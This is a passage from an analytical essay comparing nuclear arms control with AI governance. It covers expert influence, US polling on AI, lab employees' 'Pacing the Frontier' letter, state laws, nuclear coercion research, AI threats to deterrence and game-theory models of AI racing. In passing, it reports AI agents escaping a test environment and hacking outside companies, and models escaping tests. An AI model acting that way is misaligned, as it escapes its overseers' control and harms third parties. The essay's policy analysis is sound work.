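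The test ban partly supports Maas. Experts made an agreement possible, but their disagreements also helped to keep it partial. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on a network of listening posts to detect tests. American scientists then found that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than they had thought. Opponents of a ban, including Teller, also argued that a country could hide a test by muffling it in a large underground cavity. The 1963 treaty banned only the kinds of test that governments could detect without inspectors.

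The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, is the better example for Maas's argument. In the 1960s American scientists argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because the other side could overwhelm them cheaply by adding warheads. They made this case to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, where experts from both sides met privately. The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, rejected the argument when American leaders made it in 1967, but five years later his government signed the treaty. It had other reasons to sign, including the cost of defences and fear of America's technical lead, so it is hard to say how much the scientists contributed.

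When the US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptor missiles near cities such as Boston and Chicago, residents protested and scientists spoke at their meetings. President Nixon moved most of the sites away from cities in 1969, and that summer the Senate kept the programme by a single vote.

Experts have much less influence when a government doesn't want their advice. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed Nikita Khrushchev a note opposing new tests. Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians, and the tests went ahead.

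Experts also warn the public about AI, but McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that they are closer to commercial interests than the government's nuclear scientists were. Large sums of money may distort their advice. He still credits experts with helping to persuade the Biden administration to replace voluntary guidelines with binding safety rules in an October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty would have been harder to undo, although the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

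### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 24–28 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Respondents could answer "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

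Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported similar results among 1,005 registered voters in January, but its question was about the *use* of AI. Someone worried about chatbots in schools could answer "too fast" without having any view on frontier models.

Support for regulation is also broad. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less. The wording of a question can make opinion look more one-sided than it is. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 80 percent chose the public interest and 19 percent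 chose innovation. But when the September poll let people rate each goal separately, about half called promoting innovation extremely or very important.

Opinion on an international agreement is much less settled. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults (margin of error 2.5 points). Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, yet most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A treaty that slowed both countries could satisfy both wishes. But when Fox News asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, they split 51 to 49. Six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. A president could therefore claim public support either for negotiating with China or for racing it.

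These polls don't show that the public is well informed. In an essay quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, complained that society did not seem to recognise what was coming. He sells the technology, so he has a reason to call it momentous. But he has access to unreleased models, and the public can't check what he says about them.

Another obstacle is that the danger is hard to see in daily life. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that models escaping from tests are too remote from most people's experience to create lasting political pressure, especially since such escapes have not yet caused widespread damage. The fallout protests support this, since parents could worry about contaminated milk without understanding hydrogen bombs.

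### The employees' letter

Company employees know far more than the public. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

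The lab employees fared much better than Szilard's petitioners. They could publish their letter, and a day later the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the letter and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Even so, many employees were cautious. Of the 1,134 signers in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, 267 were anonymous.

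Employees also learn from such letters what their counterparts at rival companies think. In an earlier letter on military AI, Google and OpenAI staff accused the government of playing the companies off against each other. They said this works only "if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

It is less clear that "Pacing the Frontier" changed what anyone builds. The companies gave up little by endorsing it, because it asked the government to act and did not bind them. Altman had his own reasons for concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying after the break-ins that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Trump, whose government would have to build the tools, has resisted slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

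### The Security Council and the state legislatures

The warnings have also reached the United Nations, where Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on AI on September 23, 2026, according to the Associated Press. The council can make decisions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. The two men who told the council about the danger also run companies that its members might want to restrain.

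The American states of California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI. California's law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's will generally give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The California and New York laws supply some of the facts that public debate has lacked, but neither requires a company to get the state's approval before training or releasing a model. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it.

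In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, the sponsors of the three states' laws (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) call on the developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify. They say this should not replace government action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond. An agreement among the companies might well make AI development safer, but elected representatives would have no vote on its terms.

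### A president's launch and a company's release

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Rebecca Gibbons compares the power of AI company heads with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In both cases, one person can make a decision that may harm millions. Polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with giving a president this power, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Some people in AI have the same worry about company heads, and a former colleague of Sam Altman reportedly said that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button".

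Gibbons thinks the comparison fails on restraints. Voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can start to remove him under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. A company head answers to investors, and the board can dismiss him. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

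In an actual launch, though, the restraints on the president may be weaker than they look, because impeachment takes weeks and a launch takes minutes. A company head usually has months to decide on a release, can start with a few customers, and can withdraw a closed model afterwards. Company heads also don't always decide alone. The US executive branch has reviewed proposed releases since June 2026, according to the Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* The suspension of Claude Fable 5 that month showed that the executive branch could also overrule a company after release. This is a real check on companies, but the public has little part in it.

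Comparing a release to a launch also leaves out the decision to build the model. The Mint opinion column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes that private companies started and funded AI development. Roosevelt and Attlee hid their bomb programmes from voters, who could still vote them out later, but nobody elected the people who approve training runs.

### Where the claim holds for AI

The claim that public debate is limited holds best for the earliest decisions, such as whether to train a more capable model or use it inside the company. Outsiders often learn of these only afterwards, if at all. The claim is weaker for releases, which governments now sometimes delay or reverse. It is weakest for data centres, because a company needs permission to build one and can't hide a building that uses so much land and electricity. Data centres have become an issue in major races in the 2026 midterm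 elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a moratorium on new ones until there are strong national safeguards. The residents who fought missile sites in 1969 had similar advantages. Like them, people who object to a data centre may care more about their own neighbourhood than about the technology, and the developer may build elsewhere.

All of this evidence comes from the United States. The claim that public debate is limited is much closer to the truth in China, where the Communist Party controls the press and there are no competitive national elections. The same was true of the Soviet Union, which still signed the test ban in 1963. Public pressure on one government can be enough for an agreement if the other has its own reasons to want one. But that pressure may also weaken the first government's bargaining position, because its rival can wait for voters to demand concessions.

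## Estimating the advantage of having the technology when rivals do not

A government that expects to dominate its rivals by being the only one with a technology will hesitate to accept limits, even under public pressure, but it may be overestimating its advantage. People often fail to distinguish between what a technology can do, what its owner can get from other countries because of it, and how long that gain lasts. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, by far the most powerful weapons in the world, but it got surprisingly little from the Soviet Union in that time.

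Asymmetric advantage is the gain from having a technology while a rival lacks it. A strong state can use it to extend its power. A weak state can use a powerful technology to offset a stronger state's army and economy, even if its rivals have the technology too. Nuclear weapons turned out to be much more useful for protecting weak states than for extending the power of strong ones.

### One bomb and 220 bombers

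The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The B-29 that dropped it could carry about ten tons of ordinary bombs, so in explosive force the atomic bomb equaled about 1,500 bomber loads. But the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated after the war that 220 B-29s carrying ordinary bombs could have caused the same damage and casualties.

One huge explosion wastes much of its force on whatever is closest. The area a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its force, so a 15,000-ton explosion flattens only about 600 times as much as a one-ton bomb. About 600 one-ton bombs, or 60 bomber loads, could therefore flatten the same area if they were evenly spread. The survey's figure is presumably higher because the atomic bomb also killed with heat and radiation.

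American bombers could destroy cities before the atomic bomb existed. On the night of March 9, 1945, about 280 of them burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. The atomic bomb let one aircraft cause as much destruction as a fleet, but that only helps a country with many bombs. The United States had about 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948.

### What the American monopoly obtained

Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it, and the meeting ended without agreement. The American monopoly on the bomb did not stop Soviet-backed communists from taking full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary over the next few years, or from seizing power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

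The monopoly may have helped more in Berlin. In June 1948 Stalin cut off the western half of the city by road, rail and canal. Truman sent B-29s to Britain to hint at a nuclear threat, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Western aircraft flew in food and coal for almost a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, perhaps because Stalin feared a war with a nuclear power. But his country had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, so he had good reason to avoid another war anyway.

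Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks the American monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look frightened. That fits both cases, since the bomb may have helped the United States keep West Berlin but did not make Stalin give up anything he already held.

One reason for this was that the United States had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. There were also political reasons. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. These political reasons depended on the attitudes of American leaders and voters, so they are a poor guide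 to what a more ruthless government would do with a monopoly.

### Do nuclear weapons help a state get its way?

Political scientists have tried to answer this by studying larger sets of cases. They distinguish deterrent threats, which warn an opponent not to do something, from compellent threats, which demand that the opponent change its behaviour or give something up. Compellent threats matter most here, because a state that wants to dominate others has to make them do things.

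Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that compellent threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. *Standoffs*, a chapter in their later book, describes the data, which cover 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 and 242 challenger-target pairs. Nuclear states did no better even when the target had no nuclear weapons.

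They offer three explanations. Challengers usually want to take something, such as territory, and a nuclear attack might destroy it. Using the bomb would also bring sanctions and isolation, and might push other countries to build their own. Finally, a challenger's survival is rarely at stake, so its opponents doubt that it would accept those consequences. Britain's bombs did not help it force Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and America's did not persuade Iraq to leave Kuwait without a fight in 1991.

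In the same journal issue, Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found, across 52 observations, that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that a nuclear war would hurt the stronger side less, so it can run a greater risk of one, and the weaker side backs down. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

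Kroenig's result looks less secure in light of Higgins's *Survivability Not Superiority*. The data include each pair of countries twice, once from each side, so the 52 observations come from only 26 pairs. Superior and inferior states also differed in so many other ways that the result depends heavily on the statistical model. Higgins found a more consistent link between winning and being able to retaliate after an attack.

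Sechser and Fuhrmann object to how Kroenig's source data define victory. In 1964, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo. The database counts this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow had denounced the rescue, even though the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 percent of the crises in the database contain no coercive threat.

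Their own study is weak in a different way, because most of the threats in it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, includes Dan Reiter's objection that only 19 of the threats were overtly nuclear. He compares the others to a traffic officer's directions, which drivers follow or ignore without thinking about the gun in her holster.

Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both camps have drawn unwarranted conclusions, mainly because they pay too little attention to which crises happen. A state that expects to lose will often give way early, so the crises that continue tend to be between well-matched opponents. An arsenal could therefore be very useful without making its owner more likely to win the crises that historians can count. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result holds after allowing for this selection,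 but such corrections depend on guesses about crises that never took place.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is more relevant to concerns about a monopoly than Kroenig's, because it includes nuclear states' threats against non-nuclear ones, which Kroenig's leaves out. Neither study shows that nuclear weapons are useless, since both are about winning disputes and a bomb can be worth having just to discourage invasion.

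### Why more weapons stop adding much

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Once both sides have it, neither can attack the other without losing cities, no matter how many more weapons it has. The strategist Bernard Brodie anticipated this in 1946, arguing that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, a side with 6,000 would have little advantage over a side with 2,000. The value of extra bombs levels off because there are only so many cities to destroy.

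In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a smaller state can outbid a larger one if it cares more about the outcome.

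North Korea is his main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that with no ally would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Now an invader would have to be sure of destroying every North Korean nuclear weapon, and America's thousands of warheads don't help much with that. But North Korea had already survived for half a century without the bomb, protected by China and by artillery that could hit Seoul, so the bomb explains only part of its security.

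If extra weapons add so little, it is odd that the superpowers built so many. The American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet one at about 40,000. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies which find that states kept trying to make their rivals' weapons vulnerable, as though superiority still gave them an advantage. Rivalry between armed services, or fear of what the other side might invent, probably explains some of this behavior.

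There is a serious argument for having more nuclear weapons than retaliation requires. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible before they can be used. Losing two cities is much less terrible than losing twenty, and a president who expected to lose only two might make more believable threats. On this view, extra weapons still add value after both sides can retaliate, though less than before. Most academics doubt that they add enough to matter, because no president would consider losing two cities a victory.

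### Four routes to an advantage from AI

A nuclear weapon does one thing, so what its owner gains is fairly clear. The gain from AI is harder to estimate because AI could strengthen a state in several ways at once. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security officials, describes many of these ways. The most important are hacking, faster research, military planning and economic growth.

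The evidence is strongest for hacking. In AISI's tests in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks. It also completed the 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. These figures show what the model can do to a network with no defenders, but not how often it would break into a well-guarded military network or whether a break-in would benefit the model's owner.

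**Faster research** could matter more in the long run. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 navies would have a century's worth of new methods for finding submarines, and the last of America's planned *Columbia*-class submarines would be obsolete before its first deployment. This scenario is an illustration rather than a prediction, and it assumes that AI speeds up every part of the work. If building equipment and testing it at sea takes half the time, and AI can't shorten that half, the pace could at most double, even if AI did everything else instantly.

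Armed forces are already using AI in military planning. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are all adding it to their military systems to process more information faster, and the Pentagon hopes for a "decision advantage" in a crisis. But speed doesn't necessarily improve a commander's decisions, because people under stress tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement, and the computer may omit the best option. Fearon adds that planners can't check an AI's forecast of a war against earlier cases, because each war happens only once.

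**Economic growth** could outweigh the other three, since a richer country can pay for more of everything. It is also the slowest to appear and the hardest to trace to AI.

| Route | What people have measured | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Success rates on test tasks and undefended networks | Disabling a defended military network at a chosen moment |
| Faster research | How much of its own AI research one company says its model leads | Decades of weapons research in a few years |
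| Military planning | Accuracy in forecasting world events, close to that of experts in some tests | Consistently better decisions than an enemy's in a real war |
| Economic growth | How many people use AI, about one in ten worldwide by early 2026 | Growth large enough to change the balance of power |

All the measurements in the table are of capability or use. Nobody has measured a political gain, such as a concession one government won from another because it had better AI.

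Some of these routes could help weak states too. A small country can download a model and use it to hack a large country, without spending years training a team of human hackers. But hacking is a poor substitute for a small nuclear arsenal as protection against invasion. To make a hacking threat believable, the weak state has to give some proof that it can break in, which helps its enemy find and fix the flaw, whereas a nuclear test doesn't help the enemy in this way.

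Fearon worries less about weak states than about individuals and small groups, who might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Unlike a weak state, a group without cities or territory has little to lose, so a stronger state can't easily deter it.

### Sole possession, and why it may not be enough

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country could gain an overwhelming advantage if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If AI can improve AI, they say, a small lead could grow quickly into superintelligence, and its owner could then find new weapons, break into enemy systems and perhaps overcome nuclear deterrence. In a line that the Modern War Institute quotes, they call a country with sole possession "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". They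 conclude that rivals would not wait for this to happen, and propose deterring it with threats of sabotage.

Better technology was only part of why Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs, so the Spanish conquest is not a straightforward example of technological advantage. He had steel, horses and guns, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed a large part of the population.

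Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, gives a more general reason for doubt. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity make a country powerful only as they spread through its economy, which takes decades, so the country that invents one does not always benefit most. Factories first used electric motors only to replace steam engines, and the large gains came after owners redesigned the whole building around the motors. In Ding's account, Germany led the world in chemistry before the First World War, yet the United States overtook its rivals by training many ordinary engineers and spreading new machinery across its industries.

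A little algebra shows how this affects the value of a lead. Let *T* be the lead time, *a* the time the leader needs to turn the technology into a real gain, and *b* the time its rival needs to do the same. The leader then enjoys the gain alone for

*T* + *b* − *a*

If the leader is six months ahead but takes five years to adopt the technology widely, while its rival takes four, the rival benefits six months earlier. When adoption takes years, small differences in how well two countries adopt AI can easily outweigh a lead of a few months.

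The slow-adoption argument is strongest for economic growth and weakest for hacking. A single team can use a new model to attack a foreign network within days, so *a* is close to zero and even a short lead matters. Research lies in between, since a laboratory can adopt AI quickly but a new weapon still needs factories and trained soldiers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

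Defenders of the overwhelming-advantage argument can answer that superintelligence would be unlike electricity because it could plan its own adoption, perhaps even designing the factories and writing the training manuals. Fearon doubts that this removes the delay, because people inside an organisation want different things and someone still has to settle their disagreements. I think that is right about most governments, but a dictator with obedient machines might not need to persuade many people. We have no evidence on this because nobody has built superintelligence.

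### Could AI stop a country from retaliating?

A lead in AI would be worth far more if it let the leader launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss three ways AI might make this possible: finding and destroying all the enemy's weapons, shooting down the missiles that survive, and cutting off the commanders who would order a launch. They think all three will probably stay too difficult.

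Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because radar barely works in seawater, the oceans are noisy, and the submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that pick up a submarine's wake. Using AI to search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles seems more promising, because the United States already collects more images than its analysts can study.

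The attacker has to find and destroy every weapon at once, though. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Suppose a country hides its weapons in *K* places, and the attacker has a probability *q* of finding and destroying the weapons at each one. If the attempts are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is *q* to the power of *K*. With 50 hiding places and a 95 percent chance at each, that probability is about 8 percent. If AI raises the chance at each place to 99 percent, it rises to about 61 percent. But the defender can reduce it to 13 percent by using 200 hiding places.

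Defenders can often respond cheaply, by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks or playing recordings of submarines underwater. None of this requires AI as good as a rival's. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that AI may help the hider more than the seeker, by producing so much convincing deception that it becomes a "fog of war machine".

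Missile defence has similar problems. Interceptors have less than half an hour to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle bombs in along drug-trafficking routes.

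Attacks on command systems are harder to assess, and this is where AI's progress in hacking matters most. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and Fearon proposes cutting the most important systems off from outside networks. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed. Russia built a system called Perimeter so that its forces could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network without risking war. Still, a successful hack might delay retaliation long enough for other weapons to destroy the forces that would carry it out.

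A hack would also violate the assumption in my calculation above that the attempts are independent. If one flaw disabled every launcher at once, 200 hiding places would be no safer than 50. I think this is the best reason to take the danger seriously, and it is why countries use separate communication systems with different software.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) takes the more worried view that a large enough lead could make a disarming first strike possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept part of this. Their argument depends on defenders having time to respond, and they might not have it if AI improved within weeks. There is some precedent for such a lead. The US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, before the Soviets adapted, though it could never have destroyed them all at once. A defender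 would notice a rival putting millions of new sensors in the ocean, but might not notice the rival getting much better at analysing data it already had.

Even then, a president would have to risk the country's cities on a system nobody had tried. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that many leaders would. I find their argument persuasive if AI progress is gradual, but much less so if it is very fast, where both they and their critics are guessing.

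To protect its ability to retaliate, a country may build more nuclear weapons, drive its missile trucks faster, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each of these steps makes an accident more likely, even if the rival's AI never works as feared.

### Does the value of AI level off?

Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons plateaus once a state has a secure second-strike capability. Writing in 2021, they saw "no obvious plateau" for AI. If they are right, a country would give up more by agreeing to stop developing AI than by agreeing to stop building warheads.

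Extra bombs lose value because there are only so many targets, but extra AI capability probably keeps its value because most uses of AI have no such limit. A country can always use more research or more growth. In hacking, a model's value depends on how it compares with the defender's model, so both sides have a reason to keep improving. The benefit can still level off in particular uses. Once AI has found every flaw in a program, for example, a better model adds nothing until somebody changes the code.

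However good a country's AI is, it can bring only limited political gain against a nuclear-armed state that can retaliate. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give way on what it cares about most. So AI's political value against a nuclear-armed rival may level off long before its capability does. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the country leading in AI would face no such limit against most of the others unless a nuclear power protected them.

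If AI ever made retaliation impossible, this limit would disappear and the political gain would grow from modest to enormous. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that either AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact and the winner of the race won't rule the world, or it breaks deterrence and endangers everyone, including the winner. I would add that a government can't tell in advance which outcome it is racing towards.

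This uncertainty makes AI harder to limit than nuclear missiles were in 1972. That year the United States agreed to a freeze that left it with 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had about 1,600. It could accept the smaller number partly because it had more bombers and more warheads per missile, and partly because its submarines could destroy the Soviet Union even if its other nuclear forces were lost. A government that froze its AI development while slightly behind would have no comparable assurance. Even if it had nuclear weapons, it would have to trust that its rival's better AI could not find or disable them.

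## Working out whether a state or company will build it alone

A government can prefer a world without a dangerous technology and still build it, because it can't be sure that its rivals won't. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A state arms to make itself safer, its rival arms in response, and both end up less safe. This can happen even when neither wants a war, because each can see the other's weapons but not its intentions.

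A unilateral incentive is a reason to build a technology regardless of what others do, or to build it before they can. Whether a government or company has one depends on how it values the possible outcomes. A simple game-theory model helps show which of those values would have to change for restraint to make sense.

### Two countries and four outcomes

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a technology, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how much A values each outcome. B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

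| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3 | 0 |
| A builds | 4 | 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. Building is better for A either way. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to refrain doesn't solve it because each country would gain by breaking its word.

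Now suppose that building alone is worth only 2. A still prefers to build if B builds, but it prefers to refrain if B refrains, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *q*, refraining is worth 3*q* and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so refraining is better when *q* is above 50 percent. Restraint is stable if both countries trust each other that much. Otherwise both build, and each feels that the other's decision to build justified its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

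Sole possession might be worth less than mutual restraint if the technology could harm its owner. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3, and building alone is worth 4 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. A 25 percent chance of disaster lowers the expected value of building alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and a 50 percent chance lowers it to 2. Two governments that disagree only about the risk of an accident may therefore rank building alone and mutual restraint differently.

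Much of the disagreement about the AI race is about the risk of a disaster that hurts both countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability, so a country that pauses alone loses security by definition. But the formula has no term for a shared disaster, so the paper's pessimistic conclusion results partly from its assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites Katzke and Futerman, who call the race a trust dilemma because it makes great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely, even for the country in front.

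If both countries building is the worst outcome of all, say −1 instead of 1, the game becomes chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. A country that is certain its rival will build now does better to give way and take 0. Kluth argues in a newspaper commentary, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, that chicken fits AI better than the prisoner's dilemma because the players may lose control of events. Chicken also rewards whoever commits first. A government might announce a huge AI programme just to convince its rival that it won't stop, and if both governments do this, both build and each gets −1.

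### Why a bigger prize needs better detection

Suppose sole possession is worth 4 again and the two countries have agreed to refrain. If one cheats, there is a probability *p* that the other finds out early enough to build as well. The cheater gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it is better than cheating if *p* is above 1/3.

If sole possession is worth 10, the expected value of cheating is 10 − 9*p*, so the chance of detection, *p*, must be above 7/9, or about 78 percent, to deter it. If sole possession is worth *T*, for any *T* greater than 3, *p* must exceed (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1), which is about 98 percent when *T* is 100. Anyone who believes that sole possession of superintelligence would bring world domination should therefore want almost perfect verification, while someone who expects the gains to come slowly can accept much weaker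 verification.

False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country one time in five, and the agreement then collapses and both countries build. Keeping the agreement is now worth only 2.6, so with a prize of 4, the chance of catching a real cheat has to be above 47 percent instead of 33 percent.

Repeating the game can partly replace inspection. Suppose each round leads to another with probability *w*, each side learns afterwards what the other did, and a single breach ends cooperation permanently. The algebra is the same, so *w* has to exceed 1/3 for a prize of 4 and 7/9 for a prize of 10. But a country that expects to win permanent dominance doesn't expect another round, so repetition gives it no reason to hold back.

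The calculation also assumes that the victim has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how that time might shrink during a pause in frontier AI. In the example, the follower is six months behind and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, there is gradually less to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader can therefore pause alone for longer than its lead suggests before the follower catches up.

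If both countries pause, each keeps adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can move. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

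These dates are much less reliable than their decimal places suggest, because Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes others. He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the military secrets it might expose. But his general point seems right. An agreement that is safe when governments sign it can become unsafe without anybody cheating, which is awkward for supporters of a long pause.

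### A race in which the careful lose

Developers choose how carefully to build as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how carefully to build. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

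A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Putting *µ* = 2 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows anyone's capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
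|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

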